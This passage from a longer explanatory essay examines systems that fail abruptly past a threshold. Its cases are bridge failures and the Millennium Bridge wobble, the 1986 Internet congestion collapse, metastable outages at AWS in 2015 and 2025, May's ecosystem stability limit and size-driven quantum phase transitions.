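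The proposed cycle of bridge failures can be tested against its predictions. AISC (2006), the American steel construction institute, pointed out that the next failure should have come in about 2000. Petroski had forecast the catastrophic failure of a major cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck. UAF Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported his forecast before the date arrived. But in American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004), Petroski presented footbridges as the latest example of the cycle, although the Millennium Bridge had swayed without collapsing. After a road bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover that 2007 might still be in range. If supporters can change the type of bridge, the date and the definition of failure, almost any outcome will fit the forecast.

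The choice of cases is also a problem. Five collapses give only four intervals, and many other bridges have fallen. The Angers Bridge in France collapsed under marching soldiers in 1850, killing 226 of them, and the Wheeling Bridge fell four years later. Adding these two to the list would split the first interval of 32 years into gaps of 3, 4 and 25. Sibly could reply that he wanted only failures caused by extrapolation, but identifying those takes judgement, and expecting a 30-year cycle may influence that judgement. Failures can also cluster for reasons unrelated to design. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses an American database in which failures peak in 1993, when the Mississippi flooded.

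The explanation has better support than the timetable. Tacoma fits it closely, since wind-induced movement mattered little on heavy bridges with deep trusses but became decisive on a light one with shallow girders. West Gate, in Melbourne, fits more loosely. It was a steel box-girder bridge, a type that had developed rapidly in the 1960s, according to Firth's *Learning from history*. It collapsed during construction, killing 35 people, a few months after another box-girder bridge fell in Wales.

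Joachim Scheer's book, reviewed in The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges* (2010), examines a much wider range of failures. Scheer found hardly any recent case that more detailed calculation would have prevented. Some failures came from possibilities that nobody had considered, and others from what looked in hindsight like rashness. Neglected effects do cause failures, but no one has shown how often success leads engineers to neglect them. That would require counting all the designs that engineers extended safely as well as those that collapsed.

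### The Millennium Bridge and its walkers

The Millennium Bridge is 325 metres long. Its designers kept the suspension cables very low so that it would look like a blade from the side. The low cables made the bridge unusually flexible sideways, and it was also fairly light.

Before 2000, engineers paid more attention to vertical vibration from footsteps than to sideways vibration. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) give two reasons in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*. The sideways push of a footstep is only about a tenth as strong as the downward push. Engineers also assumed that an uncoordinated crowd would produce little sideways movement, because some people would push left while others pushed right. In other words, they predicted a crowd's effect by adding up the effects of single walkers on a still floor.

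But a moving deck changes each walker's push. Suppose two people put a foot down at the same moment, one the left foot and the other the right. Each leg slants slightly outwards, so the left foot pushes the deck to the left and the right foot pushes it equally hard to the right. If the deck then moves a little to the left, it carries both feet with it while the walkers' bodies lag behind. The left leg now slants more and pushes harder, while the right leg is more upright and pushes less. This leaves a net push to the left, the way the deck is already moving, so the pair add energy to the sway without changing the timing of their steps.

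Belykh and colleagues write the average effect of one walker on the damping as *σ*. If the bridge's own damping is *c*₀ and there are *N* walkers, the total is:

*c*_T = *c*₀ + *Nσ*

Walkers can add or remove damping, depending on how their step frequency compares with the bridge's. Across the range of frequencies that the researchers simulated, *σ* was negative on average. Each additional walker then lowers the total, which reaches zero when *c*₀ + *Nσ* = 0. Solving for *N* gives the critical number of walkers:

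*N*_crit = −*c*₀/*σ*

The engineering firm Arup, which had designed the bridge, tested it with groups of walkers after it closed. Pat Dallard and colleagues at Arup published the results in 2001. The large sway began abruptly at about 165 people, according to Arup's work as cited in Belykh, Jeter and Belykh's *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016). The simulations of 2021 use a damping coefficient of 29,251 newton-seconds per metre, so the damping force is 29,251 newtons when the bridge moves sideways at one metre per second. If 165 walkers are just enough to cancel this damping, each contributes an average of −29,251 ÷ 165, or about −177 newton-seconds per metre.

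The table below applies these values to a moving mass of 113,000 kilograms, as in the same simulations. The result is an illustration rather than an independent prediction, because *σ* is itself calculated from the threshold.

| Walkers | Total damping (newton-seconds per metre) | What happens to a small sway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,300 | Halves in 5 seconds |
| 100 | 11,500 | Halves in 14 seconds |
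| 150 | 2,700 | Halves in 59 seconds |
| 165 | 0 | Stays the same size |
| 200 | −6,200 | Doubles in 25 seconds |

The 166th walker reduces the damping by the same amount as the first, but turns a sway that would have persisted into one that grows. Someone who looked only at the size of the sway with 100 people on the bridge might have found nothing wrong, but measuring how quickly the sway died away would have shown that the walkers had already cancelled more than half of the damping. Under the table's assumptions, extending that trend in a straight line would have given the right threshold.

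People in a real crowd walk and keep their balance in different ways, and the critical number varied widely between simulations. In the more realistic models, the sway levelled off as the walkers adjusted their steps.

Arup fixed the bridge with dampers, which absorb the energy of a structure's movement. One common type, the tuned mass damper, is a weight on springs that moves against the structure, and resistance to the weight's motion turns its energy into heat. Dampers increase *c*₀, and the critical number rises in proportion. With the values above, doubling the damping would raise the threshold from 165 to 330 people, and a crowd of 1,650 would require ten times the original damping.

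### Did the walkers fall into step?

The best-known explanation is that the crowd synchronised. A slight sway led some people to step in time with the bridge, their combined push increased the sway, and more people fell into step. This is also positive feedback, but it works through the timing of footsteps. Steven Strogatz and colleagues published a mathematical version of this idea in 2005. It represented each walker only by a "phase", or position in the cycle of steps, which the bridge's movement could advance or delay.

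Four days after the bridge opened, the physicist Brian Josephson had suggested that the problem came from people's efforts to keep their balance, as when several people stand up at once in a small boat, and had little to do with walking in step. Arup's tests found that each walker contributed negative damping on average, but did not settle whether synchronisation caused this.

Observations of other bridges mostly support Josephson. In the most definitive study that Belykh and colleagues found, only about 20 per cent of a crowd walked in time with the bridge. John Macdonald, one of the team, put motion sensors on the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol for a balloon festival. The crowd set off two sideways vibrations at once, and neither matched the average walking frequency. Films of the Millennium Bridge show dozens of people rocking together, but they do not establish that their feet landed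 together, because people on a swaying deck will rock their upper bodies with it.

Belykh and colleagues then simulated three kinds of walker, adding them to the bridge one at a time. One kind could not change the timing of their steps, and the bridge still became unstable. Another kind synchronised readily, but only after the total damping had fallen below zero and the sway had begun to grow. In these simulations, synchronisation was therefore a result of the sway, although it made the sway worse in extreme cases. In 2016, two of the researchers had thought that walking in step was necessary for a large sway, but suspected that it did not start one.

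The newer theory is weakest on how people balance. In one model, walkers added energy to the sway when they placed their feet according to their sideways speed relative to the ground beneath the bridge, but removed energy when they judged their speed relative to the deck. Laboratory experiments with virtual reality give limited support to the first rule. The simulations show that people who are out of step can start the sway, but they don't rule out that synchronisation helped start it in London.

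The answer matters to designers because, if people have to fall into step, a bridge should be safe as long as its natural frequency is far from any normal walking pace. Belykh and colleagues call that conclusion potentially dangerous because walkers in their simulations could produce negative damping over a wide range of frequencies. In the University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained*, Macdonald says that the wobble can happen on virtually any long bridge with a large enough crowd.

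### Earlier warnings

Bridges had swayed sideways under pedestrians before. Belykh and colleagues found at least 30 cases, although some were reported after 2000. Their detailed reports begin in 1972 with the Erlach Footbridge in Germany, which swayed strongly when 300 to 400 people crossed it. A crowd of 100,000 made the Bosporus Bridge in Istanbul sway on its opening day in 1973. The Auckland Harbour Bridge swayed during a demonstration in 1975, and the Golden Gate Bridge swayed during its fiftieth anniversary celebrations in 1987. In 1993, engineers published measurements from the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, which had carried up to 2,000 pedestrians at a time. A footbridge in Paris swayed in 1999, the year before the Millennium Bridge opened.

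These bridges differed in size, shape and material, and the incidents happened in many countries over almost 30 years, which may be why designers did not treat them as one problem. The general formula for the critical number did not exist in 2000, and nobody could have calculated the threshold reliably from the behaviour of a single walker. But the earlier incidents were reason enough to test the finished bridge with a crowd, and a test with a few hundred people would probably have revealed the sway before the bridge opened to the public.

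## Computer networks that stay collapsed: the Internet in 1986 and Amazon's cloud in 2025

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, two sites 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40, or about five characters per second. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, calls this the first of a series of "congestion collapses" on the Internet. He and his colleague Mike Karels traced the problem to the way computers responded to delay.

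### How sensible senders filled the network with copies

A computer sends a file over the Internet by cutting it into packets. The receiving computer returns an acknowledgement when packets arrive. If the sender gets no acknowledgement within a time limit, it sends the packet again, since the first copy may have been lost. On the way, packets pass through gateways, machines that forward traffic between networks. If the outgoing line is busy, the gateway holds packets in a queue.

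The rule causes trouble when the wait in the queue becomes longer than the time limit:

1. More traffic arrives than a line can carry, so a queue builds up and packets take longer to get through.
2. Some acknowledgements arrive too late, and the senders resend packets that are still in the queue.
3. The copies make the queue longer, so more time limits expire and the senders make more copies.
4. The gateway runs out of memory and discards packets, which the senders then resend as well.

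The line is now fully busy, but it mostly carries duplicates.

Delay also grows faster than traffic does. If *ρ* is the share of the network's capacity in use, the average delay is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − *ρ*). Packets take twice as long as on an empty network at 50 per cent of capacity, four times as long at 75 per cent, and ten times as long at 90 per cent. Delays also become more variable. The standard software of the time set its time limit for resending packets at twice the recent average delay, and Jacobson calculated that this could cope with a load of at most 30 per cent. Above that, computers would start resending packets that were only late.

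Jacobson described the queue with a simple equation, in which *L* is the average queue length in one short interval and *i* numbers the intervals:

*L*ᵢ = *N* + *γL*ᵢ₋₁

*N* is the normal flow of new traffic. The second term is traffic left over from the previous interval, including the retransmissions it causes. The queue settles at 2*N* if *γ* is 0.5, but grows by at least 20 per cent in every interval if *γ* is 1.2. This is the same kind of exponential growth that negative damping produced in the bridges.

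### How Jacobson and Karels fixed it

Jacobson based his remedy on a principle he called conservation of packets. Once a connection is running steadily, a sender should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. The sender times new packets by the acknowledgements it receives, because each one shows that a packet has arrived.

A sender on a new connection has no acknowledgements to time its packets by, so older software sent a burst of packets as fast as the local network allowed. A computer on a fast office network could deliver eight packets to the first gateway at 200 times the speed of the long-distance line. Under "slow start", the sender begins with one packet and increases its allowance by one for each acknowledgement. The allowance therefore doubles with every round trip, from one packet to two, then four, then eight.

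"Congestion avoidance" deals with a network that is already busy. Damage destroyed fewer than 1 per cent of packets on most routes, so a missing packet nearly always meant that a queue had overflowed. When a time limit expires, the sender halves its allowance, because the queue can grow exponentially and traffic has to fall at least as quickly. While acknowledgements keep arriving, it raises the allowance by only about one packet per round trip, since a network is easy to overload and slow to recover.

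Neither rule works if the sender treats late packets as lost. So Jacobson and Karels also changed the timer to allow for how much delays varied, which almost eliminated unnecessary retransmissions.

Jacobson compared the old and new software on two workstations joined by a line that could carry 20 kilobytes per second. Without slow start, the connection achieved 7 kilobytes per second and sent almost all the data at least twice, some of it five times. With slow start, it wasted nothing on retransmissions and averaged 16 kilobytes per second, counting the two seconds it took to get up to speed. The test covered one connection, not a whole congested network, but Jacobson wrote that early users also found the new software fairly good at handling congestion.

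### A warning in 1984

John Nagle, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, had described this collapse in January 1984, almost three years before it happened. Ford Aerospace ran a private network linking sites in Michigan, California and England. Its long-distance lines were heavily loaded, and its line speeds ranged from 1,200 to 10 million bits per second. In *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, Nagle (1984) explained how delays could lead computers to send more and more copies of the same packets, and he named the result "congestion collapse". He and his colleagues had deliberately pushed their own network into this state and found that it stayed there.

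Nagle also explained why few others had noticed the danger. Most people used these communication rules on the ARPANET, the American defence research network from which the Internet grew. It had plenty of spare capacity, and its switching machines could hold back computers that sent too much data. Nagle warned that these protections were no longer enough, because the ARPANET had recently split in two and other kinds of network were connecting to it. As with suspension bridges before Tacoma, the record of trouble-free operation came from conditions that were disappearing.

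According to Nagle, adding memory to the gateways would not help either. A longer queue would delay the collapse, but packets would wait longer in it, so an even larger share of them would be duplicates.

Nagle didn't predict when the wider Internet would collapse. He expected the senders' timers to normally prevent serious trouble, and worried mainly about sudden surges. Jacobson's later calculation implied that the timers were much less effective than Nagle expected. Still, Nagle had described the mechanism, reported an experiment and given a reason to expect the problem to spread. His memo was meant to stimulate discussion, and it set no standard that anyone had to follow.

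### What makes a failure metastable

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, gave a general name to collapses of this kind. In a metastable failure, a system's own feedback keeps it overloaded after the event that started the overload has ended. Their account has three main elements:

- A system in a **vulnerable state** handles its normal load but could not recover from a large enough temporary overload.
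- A **trigger** causes that overload. It may be a surge in demand or a brief loss of capacity.
- A **sustaining effect**, such as repeated requests, keeps the overload going.

One of their examples is a database that can serve 300 queries a second, used by an application that retries every failed query once. Suppose users generate 280 queries a second. The database answers all of them. Then the network fails for a few seconds, and a backlog forms. The application stops waiting for the late queries and sends them again, so the database now receives up to 560 queries a second. It wastes time answering queries that the application is no longer waiting for, which makes new queries late too.

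At a load of *L*, the database may have to handle 2*L* queries a second. If this is less than 300, it can always catch up, so it is safe from any trigger only when *L* is below 150:

| Queries from users per second | With one retry each | In normal operation | After a large trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | Works | Recovers |
| 140 | 280 | Works | Recovers |
| 160 | 320 | Works | Can stay overloaded |
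| 280 | 560 | Works | Can stay overloaded |

More generally, if a system has capacity *C* and retries each failed request up to *k* times, it is safe from any trigger when its load *L* is less than *C*/(1 + *k*). With three retries instead of one, the database's safe limit falls from 150 to 75. An operator who watches only whether queries succeed won't notice this limit, because the database works equally well on either side of it.

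In experiments reported in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) found that whether a vulnerable system collapses also depends on how large the trigger is and how long it lasts. A database handling 160 queries a second might survive a disturbance that would cause one handling 280 to collapse.

Operators often accept the risk because running below the safe limit is expensive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second and sits behind a cache, a fast store of recent answers. If the cache answers 90 per cent of requests, the whole system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache then fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible to avoid.

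### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and software over the Internet. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in its northern Virginia region started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours, even though engineers repaired the original fault in under three hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the sequence in detail.

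The first fault affected DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs connect to DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the Internet's directory. AWS kept this directory entry up to date with several copies of an automatic program. One copy was running unusually late and replaced the current entry with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old entries, then deleted it. This left DynamoDB without an address in the region at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and the automatic system couldn't repair the entry. Engineers restored it by hand at 2:25 am.

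By then the fault had disrupted the system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. The system holds a temporary lease on each server and must check the server every few minutes. These checks relied on DynamoDB, so they failed, and leases slowly expired across the region. Existing virtual computers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

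When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out before it could finish them. It then queued more attempts, which kept it too busy to finish those either. AWS says the manager had entered "congestive collapse".

A made-up example shows why the number of servers mattered. Suppose a manager can complete 100 leases a second, divides its effort equally among all outstanding requests and abandons any request after 300 seconds. With 20,000 servers, it finishes all the leases in 200 seconds. With 40,000, it needs 400 seconds, so every request expires and the manager starts again with nothing done. The threshold in this example is 30,000 servers. The real system was more complicated, but it also could not finish the work within the time limit.

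AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 am, after trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the manager's computers, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 am, every server had a lease again.

Other backlogs then delayed the recovery. EC2 could start new virtual computers, but the system that sets up their network connections had fallen behind. Automatic health checks found some of the new machines unreachable and removed them from service, then put them back when a later check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the checking system, which began removing working capacity from service. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36 am. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 pm.

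AWS could have predicted the server manager's collapse without predicting the directory fault, whose precise timing would have been hard to foresee. Any long interruption to DynamoDB would have made the leases expire, so AWS needed to know whether the manager could renew them all at once. Normal operation gave little information about recovery, just as Givaudan's successful batches gave little information about a reactor with its vent shut. AWS already tested its systems at large scale, and after the outage it said it would add tests of the manager's recovery process.

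### A similar failure in 2015

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a related failure that DynamoDB had suffered ten years earlier. Each storage server regularly queried a central service for a list of the data it was responsible for. If the list didn't arrive in time, the server stopped accepting customers' requests and sent the query again.

In the months before the failure, customers had rapidly adopted a new feature that let them look up data in additional ways. For some large tables, the feature could double or triple the amount of information in these lists. The central service took longer to prepare the lists, and some requests came close to the time limit, but nothing failed as long as servers sent their requests at different times.

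At 2:19 am on 20 September 2015, a brief network problem caused many of DynamoDB's servers to send requests to a central service at once. The requests slowed each other down and timed out, and the servers retried. The extra load then affected servers that had never lost their connection. By 2:37 am, DynamoDB's error rate was far above anything in the previous three years, and it settled at about 55 per cent. Engineers tried to add capacity, but the central service was too busy to process their instructions. They paused requests to it at 5:06 am, added the capacity and had most of DynamoDB working again by 7:10 am.

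The quantity that had grown here was internal, and AWS admitted that it had not been monitoring this quantity in enough detail. This failure was easier to foresee than the one in 2025. A graph of list size or preparation time would have shown the service approaching its limit, and a test with many simultaneous requests would probably have shown that it was already vulnerable.

### How common are these failures?

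Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports (Huang, 2022, slides) from companies of various sizes to find out how often metastable failures happen. They identified 21 and added one from Twitter, where some of the researchers worked. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations.

The public cases had several things in common:

- About 45 per cent of triggers involved engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations or hidden software bugs. About 35 per cent of incidents involved a surge in load.
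- Some 45 per cent of incidents had more than one trigger.
- Retries sustained more than half of the failures.
- Engineers reduced the load directly in more than 55 per cent of cases.
- The most common duration was between four and ten hours, and the longest outage lasted just over three days.

The 21 cases found in 600 reports (3.5 per cent) don't reliably show how often such failures happen, because companies mostly publish reports on serious outages and many reports lack detail. The researchers also had to use their judgement, and marked some cases as only plausible. Metastable failures can be severe, however. The researchers attributed at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade to them, including the one in 2015.

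Bronson and colleagues compared metastable failures to "black swans", events that nothing in the past suggests are possible and that are easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. The comparison may describe how these failures look to the operators of a particular service, but as a claim about the whole class, it is hard to reconcile with Nagle's memo. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper in a blog post but also thought it overstated how new the problem was. He pointed out that similar failures are well known in control systems, health care and operations research.

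### Predicting a collapse before it happens

Engineers can load-test a particular service to find out whether it is vulnerable, but the tests are slow and expensive, and there are too many combinations of settings to try them all. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines methods of increasing realism. The first is a mathematical model that runs in seconds. A simulation then checks the model's predictions in minutes, and an emulator, which runs a dummy service on real cloud computers, takes hours. Finally, engineers test the most dangerous settings on the service itself.

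The mathematical model is a Markov chain, which calculates the chance of each next step from the present state alone. The state here consists of the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to be retried. For every combination of the two, the model gives which way the system will probably move. The queue tends to empty from some combinations and to fill up and stay full from others.

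Their example is a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. By the formula above, this server is safe from every trigger only if it receives fewer than 10/6, or about 1.7, requests a second, so it is vulnerable even at half its capacity. The researchers simulated a ten-minute surge of 15 requests a second and then returned the load to five. As the Markov chain had predicted, the server was still stuck when the simulation ended 30 minutes later if its queue had room for 150 requests, but it recovered if the queue had room for only 35.

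The difference comes from how long requests wait. At ten requests a second, a request at the back of a full 150-place queue waits about 15 seconds, and the client gives up long before then. In a full 35-place queue it waits about 3.5 seconds, so the client is still there to receive the answer. Nagle made the same point about memory 41 years earlier.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, show that the retries are essential to this behaviour. In the standard model of a single queue without retries, a server that can handle more than its average load always clears a backlog, in a time proportional to the backlog's length. In one of their simulations with retries, the server could handle ten requests a second and normally received 9.5. After a surge, its queue stayed full for at least ten minutes. Reducing the load to eight requests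 a second let it recover quickly, so their model can also help operators decide how much traffic to hold back.

The Markov chain replaces individual timers and retry counts with averages, and it becomes less accurate as retries multiply. Alvaro and colleagues had to adjust its settings using simulation data before its numerical predictions were good. The simulation had errors too. After the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20 per cent higher in the emulator than in the simulation, and Isaacs and colleagues had not yet found out why. They consider the results of little practical use until a test on the real service confirms them. But they have modelled a range of failures in AWS services with fairly simple descriptions, which suggests that engineers don't need to reproduce every detail to find a dangerous setting.

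Operators can also watch for an overload as it begins. *RetryGuard* (2025) shows that the rate of retries rises sharply once the load passes capacity, so counting retries gives a dependable alarm. But this alarm only detects an overload in progress, so it can't show that a system running normally at half capacity is vulnerable.

### Symptoms or causes?

Another group has tried to find the smallest model that can get stuck. In Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, a server handles three requests per round and its queue holds ten. If more than four requests are waiting, clients send copies of the excess, up to three per round, and the copies join the queue one round later. The table below applies these rules to a single burst of requests, with no new requests afterwards:

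| Size of burst | Waiting after 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

After a burst of ten, the server handles three requests in every round and receives three copies, so the queue never empties. With one fewer request, the delay would have been short. The researchers proved that a system in their model can get stuck like this only if it contains a feedback loop. But a loop isn't enough, because an ordinary queue without retries also contains one and always drains.

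In June 2026, most of the same group argued in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that the usual definition of metastable failure describes symptoms, namely long delays and little useful work, instead of causes. The definition can also miss failures with other symptoms, such as one at a large gaming company where the number of active servers repeatedly rose and fell.

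Their alternative starts from what they call a metastable fault, a loop of components in which each would settle down by itself but can disturb the next while settling. In a retry storm, the server works through its queue and the clients resend unanswered requests, as their designers intended. The retries lengthen the queue, and while the server processes old copies, the clients' new requests go unanswered.

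Whether a fault of this kind causes a failure also depends on the order in which the components act. If the server answers original requests before copies, or if clients wait longer after each failed attempt, the system can recover without turning customers away. Jacobson's 1988 changes already included the second remedy, exponential backoff. The newer definition affects practice because it gives engineers a reason to consider the order of work as well as the amount.

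It also offers a way to rule out metastable failures in advance. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, a system with no such loop cannot have one. Engineers could check each pair of connected components for harmful effects and then look for loops. But they would first have to choose a suitable measure of how far each component is from its normal state, and the proof applies only to the interactions in the model. So far, the researchers have applied their method to models of three incidents, not to the full code of a running service. They call it a modest first step. They also note that a fault can connect components from different layers of software, which makes the fault hard to find without knowing what went wrong.

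## Mathematical models in which size alone changes behaviour

The people responsible for T2's reactor, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and Amazon's server manager all lacked a test or measurement that would have warned them. Whoever writes a mathematical model specifies every part and every rule for how the parts interact, so no such information is missing, yet some models still behave in a qualitatively different way when they get larger.

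### A limit on the number of parts

For much of the twentieth century, ecologists generally believed that "complexity begets stability", as Dunne recalls in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* traces one version of this idea to Robert MacArthur, who argued in the 1950s that a food web with more species and links gives energy more paths to follow. In 1970, Gardner and Ashby simulated randomly connected systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables and found that adding connections could suddenly make them unstable. Robert May, a physicist who had become interested in ecology, derived a general formula for this threshold in 1972.

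May imagined a system of *S* parts, such as the species in an ecosystem. Each part is stable by itself, so it returns to its normal level after a disturbance. May then connected the parts at random. The chance that one part affects another is *C*, the connectance. The strength of each effect is a random number that is as likely to be negative as positive, with a standard deviation of *σ*. If *x*ᵢ is the distance of part *i* from its normal level, then for small disturbances:

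rate of change of *x*ᵢ = −*x*ᵢ + Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

The first term pulls the part back to normal, and the sum is the total push from all the parts that affect it. May found that a large system is almost surely stable if *σ*√(*SC*) is less than 1 and almost surely unstable if it is greater.

The square root appears because the parts' effects on one another partly cancel. About *SC* other parts affect each part, some pushing it up and some down, so quadrupling their number only doubles the combined push. That push is typically about *σ*√(*SC*), while the part's tendency to correct itself has a strength of 1. Above the threshold, the parts disturb each other faster than they can recover.

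If *σ* is 0.3 and *C* is 0.1, the threshold is 1/(0.3² × 0.1), or about 111 parts. The formula also gives the speed of recovery. Any disturbance is a mixture of patterns across the whole system, each growing or shrinking at its own rate, and the highest of these rates is about *σ*√(*SC*) − 1. In the table, one unit of time is roughly how long an isolated part takes to lose 63 per cent of a disturbance.

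| Parts | Average number of parts affecting each one | *σ*√(*SC*) | The most persistent disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.47 | Halves in 1.3 units |
| 50 | 5 | 0.67 | Halves in 2.1 units |
| 100 | 10 | 0.95 | Halves in 13.5 units |
| 125 | 12.5 | 1.06 | Doubles in 11.4 units |
| 200 | 20 | 1.34 | Doubles in 2.0 units |

The system recovered at 25, 50 and 100 parts, so someone who checked only for recovery might expect it to recover at 125 too. Timing the recoveries would show a warning sign, because they slowed sharply as parts were added. The Millennium Bridge's sway would have been a similar warning sign.

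The number of parts matters here only because the connectance stays the same, so each part in a larger system has more neighbours. If each part always had ten neighbours, *SC* would stay at 10 and the system could grow without limit and without becoming unstable. May also concluded that species which interact with many others should do so weakly, and he pointed out that grouping the interactions can make a system more stable. In Gardner and Ashby's simulations, systems of 12 species with 15 per cent connectance were almost never stable, but 35 per cent were stable when roughly the same number of links joined the species into three separate groups of four.

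### Real systems are not random

*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's model as a null model, a deliberately featureless baseline. Rainforests and coral reefs persist despite containing huge numbers of interacting species, so something about them must differ from the random case. The notes quote May's hope of explaining the "devious strategies of nature" that keep real systems stable.

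One difference is that real interactions come in pairs. More prey lead to more predators, but more predators lead to fewer prey, so the two effects have opposite signs. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) worked out how such pairs move the threshold. They compared random systems with systems made up only of predator–prey pairs, and with an equal mixture of competition, in which both species in a pair harm each other, and mutualism, in which both help each other. The first column of figures below applies their formulas to the example above. The other two give their own results for stronger interactions. All three use a connectance of 0.1.

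| Type of interaction | Largest stable system, *σ* = 0.3 | Largest stable system, *σ* = 0.5 | Largest system stable at least half the time in simulations, *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and mutualism | 41 | 14 | 17 |
| Random | 111 | 40 | 50 |
| Predator and prey | 841 | 302 | 314 |

Predator–prey pairs are stabilising because they counteract disturbances. A rise in prey, for example, produces more predators, which then reduce the prey. Competition and mutualism reinforce disturbances, so rearranging the same interaction strengths can change the threshold about twentyfold.

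The formula is only approximate at these sizes. In the simulations, half of the random systems with 50 parts were still stable, although the formula put the limit at 40. A particular system of 125 parts, as in the earlier example, might therefore be stable despite exceeding the threshold.

More realistic structure doesn't always make large systems more stable. When Allesina and Tang arranged the predator–prey pairs according to a standard model of who eats whom, the largest system that was stable at least half the time fell from 314 species to 149.

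Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, tested May's prediction on models of 116 real food webs, each with between 6 and 54 species or groups of species. They found no relationship between stability and the number of species, the connectance or the variation in interaction strength. To find out why, they shuffled the data to remove one natural feature at a time. Real food webs contain many weak interactions and a few strong ones. When the researchers replaced this pattern with a normal distribution, stability fell as complexity rose, as May's theory predicts. Breaking the link between each predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator led to a similar but weaker decline.

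The result of Jacquet and colleagues disagrees with Allesina and Tang, who calculated that weak interactions make large predator–prey systems less stable. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because their food webs were small, while the theory assumes very large systems. They also had no data on how strongly each species limits its own numbers. If species in complex webs limit themselves more, that could hide a real effect of complexity.

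Laboratory evidence is more favourable to the theory. In *Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms*, Hu, Amor and colleagues grew bacterial communities that differed in number of species and strength of interaction. As either increased, the communities went from stable coexistence to losing some species, and then to persistent fluctuations, in the order that theory predicted. Jeff Gore, the senior researcher, told MIT News that the team could trace a boundary that predicts where communities lose stability.

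Researchers still disagree about whether size itself is destabilising. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026), which reuses the title of May's paper, revisits his argument without random matrices and rejects the broad conclusion that ecologists drew from it. May's formula is a good guide to systems that roughly match his assumptions, but calculations for other systems must include their structure, which can matter more than the number of parts.

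### Lattices that change without warning

In May's model, slower recovery is a sign that the threshold is near. *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2015) presents models without any such sign.

The models are square lattices of quantum particles called spins, each with a small number of basic states. The same rules assign an energy to each arrangement of neighbouring spins everywhere on the lattice. Near absolute zero, the lattice settles into its ground state, the arrangement with the lowest total energy. Up to a certain size, the ground state is "classical", meaning every spin has a definite state of its own. In any larger lattice, the spins are entangled, so the lattice as a whole has a definite state but the individual spins do not.

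Physicists normally look for warning signs in the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a system out of its ground state. The gap closes at an ordinary phase transition, such as one caused by changing a magnetic field, but in these models it stays constant up to the threshold size.

The construction works like a puzzle with square tiles whose edges are coloured, where touching edges must match:

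1. The researchers choose tiles that can fit together in only one repeating pattern. In one example, different rows repeat every 3, 4 and 7 tiles, so the whole pattern repeats every 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 tiles.
2. A particular combination of colours appears once in each full repeat. The rules add an energy penalty wherever it occurs.
3. A lattice of up to 84 by 84 is too small to contain that combination. The tile pattern has an energy of −1, lower than that of the entangled state, which is between 0 and ½. The lattice therefore settles into the tile pattern.
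4. A larger lattice can't avoid the penalty. The energy of the best tile pattern jumps to at least ½, and the lattice settles into the entangled state instead.

A physicist who simulated every lattice from 2 by 2 to 84 by 84 would get 83 consistent results and would probably be wrong about the next one. With more states per spin, the threshold can be far beyond the reach of any simulation:

| States per spin | Largest lattice with a classical ground state |
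|---|---|
| 6 | 15 × 15 |
| 7 | 84 × 84 |
| 8 | 420 × 420 |
| 9 | about 33 million on each side |
| 10 | about 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ on each side |

The last two rows use a different set of tiles, which record the steps of a computer program. The pattern can continue until the program stops, after which no tile fits. Some very short programs run for an extraordinarily long time before stopping. The figure for ten states comes from a program for a machine with only six internal states.

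These results don't depend on fine-tuning the strength of the interactions, and the researchers proved that the effect persists slightly above absolute zero. But they designed their models to behave this way, and they thought the systems that physicists usually simulate were unlikely to do the same.

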